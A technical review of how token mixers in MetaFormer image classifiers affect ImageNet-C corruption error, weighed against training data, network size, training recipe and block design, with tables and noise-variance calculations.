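IdentityFormer, RandFormer and PoolFormerV2 seem to have no published ImageNet-C scores. Yu and colleagues left them out of their robustness table, and the 326 classifiers that Hesse and colleagues tested on ImageNet-C include neither these three nor the original PoolFormer. A later paper's appendix may still contain a score, but until one is found, any figure for these mixers is a guess based on their clean accuracy or on experiments with other networks.

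### Accuracy on clean images

The clean results cover three mixers at five sizes, all trained on ImageNet-1K at 224 pixels. The last two columns give the gain over IdentityFormer in percentage points.

| Size | Identity (%) | Random (%) | Pooling (%) | Gain from random mixing | Gain from pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S12 | 74.6 | 76.6 | 78.0 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| S24 | 78.2 | 78.8 | 80.7 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
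| S36 | 79.3 | 79.5 | 81.6 | 0.2 | 2.3 |
| M36 | 80.0 | 81.2 | 82.2 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| M48 | 80.4 | 81.4 | 82.6 | 1.0 | 2.2 |

PoolFormerV2 makes 11% to 13% fewer mistakes than IdentityFormer at every size. The gain from random mixing varies much more. S36 and M36 have the same number of blocks and differ only in width, yet random mixing adds 0.2 points at S36 and 1.2 at M36. Each RandFormer has its own frozen random matrices and only one published score, so an unlucky draw of those matrices or ordinary variation between training runs could explain the small gain at S36.

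Yu and colleagues suggest that pooling does better than random mixing because it favours nearby positions, which tend to be related in photographs. That is plausible, but the comparison can't confirm it because RandFormer also has no mixer in its first two stages.

The small networks classify images fairly well even without a mixer. IdentityFormer-S12 is 4.0 points more accurate than a ResNet-18 of the same size trained with a modern recipe, although ResNet-18 has convolutions in every block. Larger networks lose this advantage. IdentityFormer-M36, with 56.1 million parameters, reaches 80.0% accuracy, while a ResNet-101 with 44.5 million reaches 81.3%.

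Pooling also lets smaller models reach about the same accuracy as larger models that don't mix tokens. PoolFormerV2-S12, with 12 blocks and 11.9 million parameters, nearly matches IdentityFormer-S24, which has 24 blocks. PoolFormerV2-S24, with 21.3 million parameters, is slightly more accurate than IdentityFormer-M48, with 73.3 million.

Clean accuracy is a poor guide to the mCE of any single network, so these accuracies give only a rough idea of corruption error. If each point of clean accuracy goes with one to three points on corrupted images, pooling's 2.2-point lead at the M48 size would suggest an mCE about 3 to 8 points lower than IdentityFormer's. However, networks with similar clean accuracy can have very different mCEs. PoolFormerV2-M36 has a clean accuracy of 82.2%, and the other ImageNet-1K networks within a point of that in the robustness table of Yu and colleagues have mCEs from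 about 44 (Robust-ResNet, converted from plain error) to 62.0 (Swin-T). That 18-point range is far larger than any corruption gap between ConvFormer and CAFormer.

### Mixer swaps in the first PoolFormer

The original PoolFormer paper changes the mixer in finer steps, all starting from PoolFormer-S12.

| Mixer | Learned parameters (millions) | Multiplications (billions) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
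| Identity | 11.9 | 1.8 | 74.3 |
| Random matrix in all stages | 11.9 (plus 21 frozen) | 3.3 | 75.8 |
| Pooling, 3 by 3 | 11.9 | 1.8 | 77.2 |
| Pooling, 5 by 5 | 11.9 | 1.8 | 77.2 |
| Pooling, 7 by 7 | 11.9 | 1.8 | 77.1 |
| Pooling, 9 by 9 | 11.9 | 1.8 | 76.8 |
| Depthwise convolution | 11.9 | 1.8 | 78.1 |
| Pooling, then a learned linear layer across positions in the last two stages | 12.2 | 1.9 | 77.9 |
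| Pooling, then attention in the last stage | 14.0 | 1.9 | 78.3 |
| Pooling, then attention in the last two stages | 16.5 | 2.5 | 81.0 |

Replacing identity with pooling adds 2.9 points, and replacing pooling with depthwise convolution adds only 0.9 more. Pooling is a depthwise convolution with fixed weights, so most of the benefit of local mixing on clean images comes without learning any mixing weights. ConvFormer's mixer contains much more than this depthwise filter, so the 0.9 points doesn't measure the difference between PoolFormerV2 and ConvFormer.

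The size of the pooling window hardly affects accuracy up to 7 by 7. At 9 by 9, accuracy falls by 0.4 points. A window of that size is larger than the last stage's grid, which has 7 by 7 tokens.

Random mixing adds 1.5 points over identity when used in all four stages, and 2.0 when used only in the last two, as in RandFormer-S12. Random mixing in the early stages may therefore be useless or slightly harmful, at least for clean images. The evidence is weak because Yu and colleagues also changed the activation and the residual scaling between the two papers.

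Using attention in the last two stages gives by far the largest gain, 3.8 points over pooling alone, though part of it may come from this hybrid's larger size and different training settings. The learned linear layer also connects the whole grid, but it uses the same weights for every image and adds only 0.7 points. This suggests that access to distant tokens alone doesn't explain attention's gain.

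These mixers could rank differently on corrupted images. A difference of a point or less in the ablation, such as the one between pooling and depthwise convolution, is almost no help in predicting which variant would have the lower corruption error.

### How much a network loses without a mixer

How much clean accuracy a network loses without a mixer depends partly on how it is trained. In *RIFormer*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained S12-sized networks for 120 epochs and got 75.01% accuracy with pooling and 72.31% with identity (no mixing). They then tried to close that gap without restoring the mixer.

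The first method was distillation, in which a network learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger, trained network (the teacher). With a 54-million-parameter teacher and no true labels, the identity network reached 74.05% accuracy. Using the true labels as well gave 73.64%.

The second tool was a temporary stand-in for the mixer. During training, each block scales and shifts every channel $i$ of the features $M$ with learned numbers $s_i$ and $t_i$:

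$$\mathrm{Affine}(M)_i = s_i M_i + t_i - M_i$$

This operation moves no information between positions. After training, it disappears into the scale $\gamma_i$ and shift $\beta_i$ of the normalisation layer in front of it:

$$\gamma_i' = \gamma_i (s_i - 1), \qquad \beta_i' = \beta_i (s_i - 1) + t_i$$

The finished network therefore has no mixer and no additional computation. The stand-in alone barely improved accuracy (74.07%). But when Wang and colleagues also trained it to imitate the output of the pooling mixers in a trained PoolFormer-S12, accuracy rose to 75.13%, slightly above that of the pooling network with ordinary training.

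This shows that the gap between identity and pooling isn't a fixed property of the two mixers. It doesn't make pooling redundant, because the pooling network in the comparison had no teacher and might have improved with one. These figures are all for clean images. An ImageNet-C score for RIFormer would be hard to interpret, since the network might pick up some of its teacher's robustness along with its accuracy.

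Hesse and colleagues tested three BagNets on actual corrupted images. BagNets are modified ResNet-50s that score each small square patch of an image separately and average the scores. The last column of the table is clean accuracy multiplied by the share of it that remains on ImageNet-C.

| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Share kept on ImageNet-C | Implied accuracy on ImageNet-C (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
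| BagNet-9 (9-pixel patches) | 46 | 0.15 | 7 |
| BagNet-17 (17-pixel patches) | 58 | 0.22 | 13 |
| BagNet-33 (33-pixel patches) | 65 | 0.28 | 18 |
| AlexNet | 57 | 0.34 | 19 |
| SqueezeNet | 58 | 0.32 | 19 |
| ShuffleNetV2, half width | 61 | 0.36 | 22 |
| ResNet-50 | 76 | 0.51 | 39 |

BagNet-17 and SqueezeNet are equally accurate on clean images, but SqueezeNet is about 6 points more accurate on corrupted ones. BagNet-33 is 8 points better than AlexNet on clean images but no better on corrupted ones. Some other rows in the same study are doubtful, but these look trustworthy because AlexNet's implied error of 81% is close to the 79% that Hendrycks and Dietterich measured.

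Networks limited to small patches therefore seem to be more fragile than their clean accuracy would predict. Like a BagNet, IdentityFormer averages evidence from limited patches, but its patches are 63 pixels wide, almost twice as wide as BagNet-33's. It also had a much stronger training recipe, and its normalisation uses statistics from the whole image. The BagNets keep more of their accuracy as the patches grow, and it is unclear how much of the weakness would remain at 63 pixels.

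Pooling removes the patch limit almost entirely. In PoolFormerV2-S12, each 3 by 3 window widens the receptive field by twice the spacing between tokens. The blocks and the shrinking layers together take it from 7 pixels after the stem to

$$7 + \underbrace{16}_{\text{stage 1}} + 8 + \underbrace{32}_{\text{stage 2}} + 16 + \underbrace{192}_{\text{stage 3}} + 32 + \underbrace{128}_{\text{stage 4}} = 431$$

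pixels, nearly twice the width of the image. Pixels near the edge of such a field usually have little influence, but the contrast with 63 is still large. If a narrow view is what makes BagNets fragile, IdentityFormer should do worse on ImageNet-C than its clean accuracy suggests, and PoolFormerV2 should not share that weakness. This is a guess, though one that is easy to check.

How much removing the mixer reduces performance also depends on the task. In *Shaken or Stirred?*, Keuth, Kaftan and Heinrich (2025) compared six mixers in an S12-sized MetaFormer on eight datasets, seven of them medical, including microscopy and radiography images. For classification, a network trained from scratch with no mixing was very competitive, and simple mixers such as pooling or grouped convolution gave the best results. For segmentation, where the network labels every pixel, convolution was the better choice.

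One likely reason is that texture or colour within a small patch can be enough to classify some medical images, so relating distant parts matters less. Keuth and colleagues found that small windows worked better for images with one dominant object, while wider windows helped when the region of interest was larger. Their results involve different images and a different kind of difficulty from ImageNet-C, so they can't replace a corruption test. They mainly give reason to doubt that the ranking on clean ImageNet photographs holds everywhere. Their code includes local-window attention, which is missing from the robustness comparison of ConvFormer and CAFormer.

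### Pooling and random filters on disturbed images

The closest thing to a corruption score for a pooling network is probably that of EfficientFormer, which uses pooling as the mixer in its first three stages and attention only in its final blocks. In Hesse and colleagues' table, the medium version has 31 million parameters and a clean accuracy of 83%, and it keeps 69% of that accuracy on ImageNet-C. Of two networks with about the same size and clean accuracy, ConvNeXt-T, which uses convolution, keeps 65%, and DaViT-T, which uses attention, keeps 72%.

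A network can therefore use pooling in most of its blocks and still have ordinary robustness. But much of EfficientFormer's robustness could come from the attention at the end, and it was also trained with a teacher model. A network with pooling in every block could do noticeably worse.

*Robustifying Token Attention for Vision Transformers* (2023) tests pooling as an addition to attention. It reports that in some Transformers nearly all tokens attend to the same few others, so the whole pattern of attention can change if corruption damages those few. To involve more tokens, it adds a learnable average over each token's neighbourhood before attention. The attention patterns for a clean image and its corrupted copy then resemble each other more closely. This supports local averaging as a way to steady attention, but it may not apply to PoolFormer, which has no attention.

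The nearest evidence on random mixing is about deliberate attacks. In *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing*, Cazenavette, Julin and Lucey (2025) split each convolution in a ResNet into filters that mix positions and a layer that mixes channels. They left the position filters at their random starting values and trained only the channel mixing. Accuracy on clean images was only slightly lower than with full training, on both ImageNet and the small images of CIFAR-10.

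They then attacked the CIFAR-10 networks with the fast gradient sign method, which computes how each pixel affects the network's loss $\mathcal{L}$ and shifts every pixel slightly in the harmful direction:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x, y)}{\partial x}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its label and $\epsilon$ the size of the shift, which was 1/255 of the brightness range in the main comparison. The networks with frozen random filters withstood both this attack and a stronger two-step version better than the fully trained ones. Smoothing the random filters made these networks more resistant still, without reducing accuracy on clean images. The advantage of frozen filters disappeared when training included attacked images.

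Applying this to RandFormer on ImageNet-C has two problems. The corruptions in ImageNet-C don't target a particular network, and resistance to attacks often doesn't carry over to these corruptions. Hesse and colleagues compared eleven networks with versions trained on attacked images. That training raised the share of accuracy kept under attack from 0.12 to 0.52, but the share kept on ImageNet-C fell from 0.66 to 0.62.

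The random filters are also quite unlike RandFormer's random mixing. Cazenavette and colleagues gave every channel its own set of small filters. Performance dropped sharply when all channels shared one set, and dropped further with plain averaging filters. RandFormer applies the same near-uniform average to all channels, so it is closer to the versions that performed badly.

Identity filters failed almost completely in the same experiment, which seems to conflict with IdentityFormer's 74.6% to 80.4%. The results probably differ because IdentityFormer keeps ordinary learned convolutions between its stages, while identity filters replaced all learned mixing across positions in the modified ResNets.

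### Testing the released checkpoints

Measuring the missing mCEs would require no training, because Yu and colleagues released their code and models. MMClassification, a toolbox for image classification, also offers trained weights for the original PoolFormer.

Each network would only have to classify the 3.75 million images of ImageNet-C. The fifteen networks with simple mixers would together need about $3.5 \times 10^{17}$ multiplications. Training a single S12 network for 300 epochs takes about six times as many, if a training step needs three times as many multiplications as a prediction. One modern graphics card could probably finish the test within a few days.

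Running ConvFormer-S18 and CAFormer-S18 through the same code first would be sensible. If their mCEs are close to the published 51.7 and 47.4, the new scores can be compared with the published ones. If not, the image preparation probably differs, and the new scores can be compared only with each other.

Some of the resulting comparisons would say much more about the mixer than others.

| Comparison at the same size | What differs | What the difference in mCE would measure |
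|---|---|---|
| IdentityFormer and PoolFormerV2 | pooling in every block | the effect of averaging over neighbours |
| IdentityFormer and RandFormer | random mixing in the last two stages (and stochastic depth at M48) | the effect of near-uniform averaging over the grid, late in the network |
| PoolFormer and PoolFormerV2 | activation, residual scaling and biases | mainly the effect of the rest of the block, with pooling held fixed |
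| PoolFormerV2 and ConvFormer | mixer, depth, normalisation, classifier and number of parameters | the difference between two whole networks |

Comparing IdentityFormer with PoolFormerV2 would be the most valuable, because these pairs are the best controlled. Having pairs at five sizes would also give some protection against chance, although each network has only one set of trained weights.

The same scores would allow comparisons at nearly equal clean accuracy between PoolFormerV2-S12 (78.0%) and IdentityFormer-S24 (78.2%), and between PoolFormerV2-S24 (80.7%) and IdentityFormer-M48 (80.4%). If PoolFormerV2 had a clearly lower mCE in both pairs, that would suggest mixing helps with corruption beyond its effect on clean accuracy. However, the IdentityFormers in these pairs have at least twice as many blocks, so depth could also explain the difference.

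Anyone who runs the test should publish all 75 error rates for each network along with the mCE, so others can calculate relative mCE and compare the mixers on each corruption.

The existing checkpoints don't allow a clean comparison between pooling and convolution. The best candidate for one is the version of PoolFormer-S12 with depthwise convolution. Unless the weights from the original ablation are still available, someone would have to retrain that network, preferably several times, alongside a pooling version.

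## How large is the mixer's effect beside those of data, size, recipe and the rest of the block?

At 224 pixels, replacing convolution with attention in the last two stages lowers mCE by 2.4 to 4.3 points. Pre-training on more images usually lowers mCE by more than that, as does replacing an old training recipe with a modern one. Enlarging the network also lowers mCE, but only up to a point unless the training data grow too. Changing the rest of the block can affect mCE as much as changing the mixer, although the evidence for this is less controlled.

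### More training data

The networks of Yu and colleagues allow comparisons of training data with the mixer held fixed. The table shows how much pre-training on ImageNet-21K lowers mCE at 224 pixels, next to the corruption gap for networks trained only on ImageNet-1K.

| Size | Fall in ConvFormer's mCE | Fall in CAFormer's mCE | Corruption gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| S18 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 4.3 |
| S36 | 6.1 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
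| M36 | 8.1 | 7.4 | 3.9 |
| B36 | 11.3 | 10.8 | 3.7 |

For the smallest ConvFormer, pre-training on extra data lowers corruption error about as much as adding attention does. ConvFormer-S18 reaches 47.5 with pre-training, and CAFormer-S18 reaches 47.4 without it. For the largest ConvFormer, pre-training lowers the error three times as much as attention does.

The pre-trained networks in this table also differ in recipe, since only they go through a final fine-tuning phase. The 384-pixel networks are all fine-tuned, and among them pre-training still lowers mCE by 3.8 to 12.3 points for ConvFormer and 2.8 to 12.0 for CAFormer. Fine-tuning is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the drop in mCE.

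The pre-trained networks also train for longer. Ninety epochs on 14 million images is about 1.3 billion image views, compared with 380 million for 300 epochs on ImageNet-1K. These results therefore can't separate the benefit of more varied images from that of more training.

Small networks seem to gain less in other families too. Pre-training lowers ConvNeXt-T's mCE by only 0.9 points but ConvNeXt-L's by 8.3. In *Understanding The Robustness in Vision Transformers*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2022) found a gain of 2.0 points for ViT-S, a Transformer with 22 million parameters. They concluded that a large dataset raises accuracy but does little to reduce the loss under corruption, since the share of accuracy that ViT-S keeps on ImageNet-C rose only from 72% to 73%. Their larger network, FAN-L-Hybrid, with 77 million parameters, fits that conclusion less well, because pre-training lowered its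 mCE from 43.0 to 35.8 and raised the share it keeps from 81% to 85%.

### Larger networks

B36 has almost four times as many parameters as S18. With ImageNet-1K training at 224 pixels, moving from S18 to B36 lowers ConvFormer's mCE by 5.4 points and CAFormer's by 4.8. Both drops are a little larger than the corruption gap.

Nearly all of that improvement comes before the last step, from M36 to B36. That step adds about 43 million parameters, but it lowers ConvFormer's mCE by only 0.2 points and leaves CAFormer's unchanged. After pre-training, the same step lowers both by 3.4 points, and going all the way from S18 to B36 lowers ConvFormer's mCE by 12.5 points and CAFormer's by 13.0. The benefit of size therefore depends heavily on the amount of data.

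Without the extra pre-training data, making ConvFormer larger doesn't make up for its lack of attention. CAFormer-S36 has an mCE of 44.7 with 39 million parameters, while ConvFormer-B36 has 46.3 with 100 million. With pre-training, ConvFormer-M36 (57 million parameters) catches up with CAFormer-S36, scoring 38.4 to its 38.5. In that case, adding roughly 18 million parameters has about the same effect as using attention.

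"Size" also covers several changes at once. The step from S18 to S36 adds blocks and keeps the widths, while the later steps widen the layers. Yu and colleagues also raised the stochastic depth rate with size. The levelling off after M36 could reflect too little data, and poorly chosen regularisation for the largest networks could also contribute.

### The same depthwise convolution in a different block

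ConvNeXt and ConvFormer both mix tokens with 7 by 7 depthwise filters, but they build different blocks around them. A ConvNeXt block computes

$$Y = \mathrm{PW}_2\big(\mathrm{GELU}(\mathrm{PW}_1(\mathrm{Norm}(\mathrm{DW}(X))))\big) + X$$

In the ConvNeXt block, the depthwise filter comes first and works on $C$ channels. The two pointwise layers then serve as the channel MLP, and one residual connection spans the whole block. ConvFormer keeps the two residual connections of the MetaFormer block, and its depthwise filter works on $2C$ channels. ConvFormer uses StarReLU where ConvNeXt uses GELU, a smooth activation common in Transformers.

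The table pairs the networks in order of size. The last two columns give ConvNeXt's mCE minus ConvFormer's at 224 pixels.

| Pair | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet-1K only | With ImageNet-21K |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T, ConvFormer-S18 | 29, 27 | 53.2 − 51.7 = 1.5 | 52.3 − 47.5 = 4.8 |
| ConvNeXt-S, ConvFormer-S36 | 50, 40 | 51.2 − 47.1 = 4.1 | 45.6 − 41.0 = 4.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B, ConvFormer-M36 | 89, 57 | 46.8 − 46.5 = 0.3 | 41.9 − 38.4 = 3.5 |
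| ConvNeXt-L, ConvFormer-B36 | 198, 100 | 46.6 − 46.3 = 0.3 | 38.3 − 35.0 = 3.3 |

After pre-training, ConvFormer's lead over ConvNeXt is larger than CAFormer's lead over ConvFormer at every size, even though ConvFormer has fewer parameters than ConvNeXt. With ImageNet-1K training alone, only CAFormer and ConvFormer differ by much.

These differences reflect the training recipe as well as the block, because two groups trained the networks, each with its own recipe. ConvFormer's mixer also contains pointwise layers, which makes it harder to separate the mixer's effect from that of the rest of the block. Still, two networks with the same kind of spatial filter can differ in corruption error as much as a convolution network and an attention network do.

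Yu and colleagues varied one small part of the block, the activation function, under controlled conditions, but they report only clean accuracy. Replacing StarReLU with ReLU lowers ConvFormer-S18's accuracy by 0.9 points, more than the 0.6 points that attention adds. Replacing StarReLU with GELU lowers it by 0.3 points.

### Robust-ResNet

The best evidence that the surrounding architecture can lower corruption error comes from *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, in which Wang and colleagues built the attention-free Robust-ResNet. They started from four ResNets with 3 by 3 depthwise convolutions, all with about the same computation as DeiT-S, and trained every version with the DeiT recipe. They then made three changes:

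- a patch stem, which cuts the image into separate squares of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each square into a token with one linear layer
- larger depthwise filters, 11 by 11 in three of the networks and 7 by 7 in the fourth, where larger ones could make training unstable
- one activation and one normalisation layer per block instead of three of each

The table gives plain error on ImageNet-C in percent. Dividing a difference by 0.79 converts it roughly to points of mCE.

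| Block | Start | Patch stem only | Fewer layers only | Fewer layers, larger filters | Fewer layers, patch stem | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depthwise bottleneck | 50.1 | 44.3 | 49.3 | 45.2 | 43.0 | 42.3 |
| Inverted bottleneck | 47.7 | 42.5 | 47.0 | 46.7 | 41.7 | 42.1 |
| Inverted, depthwise layer moved up | 47.9 | 43.9 | 45.0 | 42.9 | 41.5 | 40.9 |
| Inverted, depthwise layer moved down | 49.0 | 43.8 | 46.4 | 43.6 | 40.7 | 41.6 |

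Together, the changes lower plain error by 5.6 to 7.8 points, or about 7 to 10 points of mCE. This reduction is at least as large as any gap in corruption error between ConvFormer and CAFormer.

The patch stem accounts for most of the improvement, lowering the error by 4.0 to 5.8 points on its own. It also lowers clean accuracy by 1.2 to 2.1 points, so its benefit can't come from better clean accuracy. Patches 8 pixels wide help about half as much, and patches 4 pixels wide don't reliably help. A stem of four stacked convolutions, which also shrinks the image by a factor of 16, changes the error by −1.7 to +0.5 points, so the coarser grid alone doesn't seem to explain the benefit.

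Removing some activation and normalisation layers lowers the error by 0.7 to 2.9 points if the right ones remain. In the third block, however, keeping only the first activation raised the error from 47.9% to 65.0%. The figures for individual normalisation layers, including the 47.0 in the table, may be unreliable. Two rows for the inverted bottleneck match two rows for another block on all five benchmarks, which looks like a copying mistake.

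Filter size is the only change to the token mixer, and its effect depends on the stem. With the ordinary stem and fewer layers, 11 by 11 filters lower the error by 2.1 to 4.1 points. With the patch stem, they change it by −0.7, +0.4, −0.6 and +0.9 points in the four networks. One plausible reason is that a 3 by 3 filter over 16-pixel squares already spans 48 pixels in the first stage, so a wider filter adds less.

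Wang and colleagues trained each of the four finished networks with three random seeds, and the standard deviations on ImageNet-C were 0.2 to 0.6 points of plain error, or about 0.3 to 0.8 points of mCE. The difference between two networks that each vary this much typically varies by about 0.7 points of mCE. The spread of the corruption gaps gave a similar upper estimate. The effect of larger filters with a patch stem is therefore hard to distinguish from zero, but the stem's own effect is far too large to be chance.

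These gains might not carry over fully to ConvFormer, which already has 7 by 7 filters and few activation and normalisation layers. But its stem uses overlapping filters instead of separate patches. Training ConvFormer and CAFormer with a 16-pixel patch stem would show whether the corruption gap remains.

### The training recipe

Controlled evidence on augmentation comes mostly from ResNet-50. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lists ResNet-50's scores under several recipes, with the architecture unchanged.

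| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE | Change in mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic recipe | 75.7 | 76.7 | |
| Label smoothing | 76.6 | 75.2 | −1.5 |
| AugMix | 76.2 | 72.8 | −3.9 |
| Mixup | 76.7 | 71.7 | −5.0 |
| TrivialAugment | 76.7 | 70.3 | −6.4 |
| Modern recipe | 80.7 | 66.5 | −10.2 |

Label smoothing trains the network to predict with slightly less than full certainty. AugMix blends several distorted copies of an image, and TrivialAugment applies one random distortion at a random strength. None of the four single changes raises clean accuracy by more than a point, but three lower mCE by about as much as attention does, or more. A recipe can therefore change corruption error with little effect on clean accuracy.

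The benefit isn't universal. For MobileNetV2, a much smaller convolution network, the modern recipe lowers mCE only from 86.2 to 86.1.

Zhou and colleagues applied the DeiT training recipe to both a convolutional network and a transformer. ResNet-50's mCE fell from 76.7 to 69.7, and ViT-S's fell from 63.5 to 57.1. The drop for ViT-S may be overstated, because its accuracy on ImageNet-C rose by only 2.9 points, which would normally correspond to about 4 points of mCE. Even so, the recipe changed mCE by at least as much as a typical swap of mixers does.

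Zhou and colleagues then added squeeze-and-excitation to ResNet-50. This module averages each channel over the whole image and uses the averages to strengthen or weaken channels. It lowered mCE by another 6.6 points, and a different way of shrinking the grid lowered it by 1.5 more. ViT-S, with the same recipe and more blocks, still had an mCE 5.4 points lower. They take this as a sign that self-attention helps, but the two networks differ in much more than the mixer.

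Some modern augmentation also overlaps with the corruption test. RandAugment, which applies a few random distortions to each training image, normally includes changes of contrast and brightness, and both are among the 15 corruptions. *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks* (2021) left out such distortions for this reason. Yu and colleagues used RandAugment and mention no such exclusion. This doesn't directly favour CAFormer over ConvFormer, because both had the same augmentation, but it could make both look better than they should beside networks trained without those distortions.

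None of these experiments changes the augmentation of ConvFormer or CAFormer. They show that changing the recipe can have a large effect, mostly in older networks that started with weak recipes. Switching between two modern recipes might have a much smaller effect.

### What the 2026 cross-recipe runs say about the optimiser

The recipe is a narrower concern for the corruption gap, because ConvFormer and CAFormer share most of their recipe but use different optimisers. In the PolyNeXt study, Wang and colleagues retrained the small ConvFormer and CAFormer with PolyNeXt's settings, and the two small PolyNeXt networks with ConvFormer's optimiser settings. The table shows the change in clean accuracy in percentage points.

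| Network | Clean accuracy with its own recipe (%) | Other optimiser settings | Other regularisation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvFormer-S18 | 82.9 | collapse to about 6% | +0.1 | collapse to about 6% |
| CAFormer-S18 | 83.5 | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| CPolyNeXt-S | 83.9 | −0.2 | not reported | not reported |
| APolyNeXt-S | 84.3 | −0.4 | not reported | not reported |

The collapse is probably weak evidence about the choice between AdamW and LAMB. PolyNeXt's settings for convolution networks also use AdamW, with the same learning rate as ConvFormer (0.004) but a quarter of the batch size. If ConvFormer was trained with those settings, the learning rate was probably too high for the smaller batches. CAFormer presumably kept LAMB and changed only its learning rate, batch size and weight decay, in which case neither model would have been trained with both optimizers.

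The PolyNeXt rows come closer to a common optimiser. APolyNeXt, the attention network, normally uses LAMB, while CPolyNeXt uses AdamW. ConvFormer's settings would put both on AdamW. With those settings, APolyNeXt's lead in clean accuracy shrinks from 0.4 points to 0.2. Separate tuning may therefore account for part of attention's advantage, although random variation between runs could also produce a change that small.

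The clean results allow a rough estimate of how much the optimiser might affect corruption error. In the pre-trained ConvFormer series, each additional point of clean accuracy comes with about three points of accuracy on corrupted images. At that rate, losing 0.4 points of clean accuracy would add about 1.5 points to mCE, compared with the S18 corruption gap of 4.3. The optimiser would need an unusually strong effect on corrupted images to explain the whole gap.

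That remains possible, because Mixup and TrivialAugment show that training can lower mCE by five or six points with a one-point change in clean accuracy. The cross-recipe runs don't test this, since Wang and colleagues report only clean accuracy for them. Running the retrained networks on ImageNet-C would directly measure how sensitive their mCEs are to these settings.

### Different published scores for the same network

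Comparing results across papers adds another source of error. *Fully Attentional Networks with Self-emerging Token Labeling* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2024) and Zhou and colleagues list Swin-T's corruption error as 59.6, but *A ConvNet for the 2020s* and Yu and colleagues list it as 62.0. This 2.4-point difference equals the smallest corruption gap. *An Effective Anti-Aliasing Approach for Residual Networks* (2020) reports a larger difference between the published ResNet-50 and its own version of the same architecture.

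| Network | Lower mCE | Higher mCE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 53.2 (Zhou and colleagues) | 54.8 (the same paper) | 1.6 |
| RVT-S, a Transformer designed for robustness | 49.4 (Yu and colleagues) | 51.4 (Zhao and colleagues) | 2.0 |
| Swin-T | 59.6 (Zhao and colleagues) | 62.0 (Yu and colleagues) | 2.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 71.4 (*An Effective Anti-Aliasing Approach for Residual Networks*) | 76.7 (published baseline) | 5.3 |
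| ConvNeXt-B | 46.8 (Yu and colleagues) | 53.6 (Yang and colleagues) | 6.8 |

The two ResNet-50s have almost the same clean error (23.5% and 23.9%), as do the two ConvNeXt-Bs (16.0% and 16.2%). Different trained weights are a likely reason for the large differences in corruption error, which would make them further examples of the recipe's effect. Different image preparation could also contribute.

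The formula doesn't seem to explain the disagreement for Swin-T, because the plain errors differ too. Zhou and colleagues report 55.4% accuracy on ImageNet-C, an error of 44.6%, while the Robust-ResNet study lists an error of 48.4%.

Agreement between papers can also be misleading, because authors often copy baseline scores from earlier tables and can copy mistakes with them. Zhou and colleagues give ConvNeXt-S and ConvNeXt-B the same accuracy on ImageNet-C, 61.7%, while Zhao and colleagues list 63.0% for ConvNeXt-B, so the 61.7% for ConvNeXt-B is probably a mistake.

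Most of these problems don't affect the corruption gaps between ConvFormer and CAFormer, because one group trained both networks and published both scores. That isn't true of ConvFormer and ConvNeXt-T, so ConvFormer's 1.5-point lead there could easily come from differences in testing.

### Which effects are larger?

The table puts the effects on one scale. The mixer's row covers all eight pairs tested at 224 pixels.

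| Change | Fall in mCE | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on ImageNet-21K | 2.6 to 11.3 | training is also longer |
| Basic to modern recipe for ResNet-50 | 7.0 to 10.2 | no test on a MetaFormer |
| Robust-ResNet's three changes | about 7 to 10 | converted from plain error, and one change concerns the mixer |
| S18 to B36, ImageNet-1K only | 4.8 to 5.4 | depth, width and regularisation all change |
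| ConvNeXt to ConvFormer | 0.3 to 4.8 | recipes and parameter counts differ |
| Convolution to attention in the last two stages | 2.4 to 4.3 | optimisers differ |

From S36 upwards, pre-training has a larger effect than the mixer, by at least 3.5 points for both networks at all three sizes. That gap is several times the likely variation between training runs, so the ranking is safe. At S18 the order is uncertain for ConvFormer, and for CAFormer the mixer's effect is somewhat larger. The ranking is also specific to this pre-training dataset, which has about eleven times as many images as ImageNet-1K. A smaller increase in data might reduce corruption error by less than attention does.

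Attention also helps more than widening an M36 network to B36 when ImageNet-1K is the only training data. With pre-training, the two gains are about equal, at 3.4 points for widening and 3.2 for attention.

The recipe's rank among these factors is less certain. Switching from a basic recipe to a modern one probably matters more than changing the mixer, but ConvFormer and CAFormer already use modern recipes, and nobody has measured how much their mCEs would change with a different one.

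The available comparisons don't reliably show whether the mixer or the rest of the block has the larger effect on corruption error. Robust-ResNet's changes have a larger effect than attention, but they were made to an older design. The more modern CPolyNeXt improves on ConvFormer about as much as attention does, but it also has a different mixer and recipe. A fair ranking would require changing the block and the mixer separately under one recipe.

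## Why might mixers pass on different amounts of corruption?

Several of these mixers average over positions, which cancels noise that differs from one position to the next. A simple calculation shows large differences in how much of this noise each mixer lets through. But the calculation can't predict mCE, because the residual connection carries noise around the mixer and most ImageNet-C corruptions aren't independent noise. The two main explanations for attention's advantage are that its weights adapt to the image and that it reaches the whole grid. CAFormer has both properties and ConvFormer has neither, so comparing them doesn't show which property matters.

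### Independent noise in a single mixer

Suppose every token carries the same signal plus its own random error, with variance 1 and no relation to the errors at other positions. A mixer that combines tokens with fixed weights $w_j$ then outputs an error with variance

$$\mathrm{Var} = \sum_j w_j^2$$

Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, use the same sum of squared weights as the noise gain of a convolution.

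Identity has a single weight of 1, so the variance stays at 1. A 3 by 3 average has nine weights of 1/9, which cuts the variance to 1/9.

For random mixing, the code of Yu and colleagues draws numbers $U$ evenly between 0 and 1 and applies a softmax. With $N$ tokens, this gives

$$\sum_j w_j^2 \approx \frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}[e^{2U}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{U}]^2} = \frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{(e^2-1)/2}{(e-1)^2} \approx \frac{1.08}{N}$$

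An even average would give a variance of $1/N$, so the random weights pass on only 8% more noise. With the 196 tokens of the third stage, the random weights reduce the variance to 0.0055.

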